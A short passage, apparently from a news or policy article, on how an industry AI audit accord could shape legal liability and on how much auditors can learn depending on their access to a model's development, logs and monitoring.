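The accord could still affect liability. In the earlier example, no developer wanted to be the first to pay for an audit that courts didn't require. If six of the largest companies start commissioning audits at about the same time, a victim's lawyer can cite the audits as an industry custom, and a company that skips them will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

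How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditors may examine. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that independent researchers should have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. An auditor with that access could read logs, study internal activity and check whether staff act on alerts. With only written policies, the auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring programme but not whether it catches anything. The companies will also choose the auditors, whose reports might later appear in court, and the accord gives those reports no legal protection.
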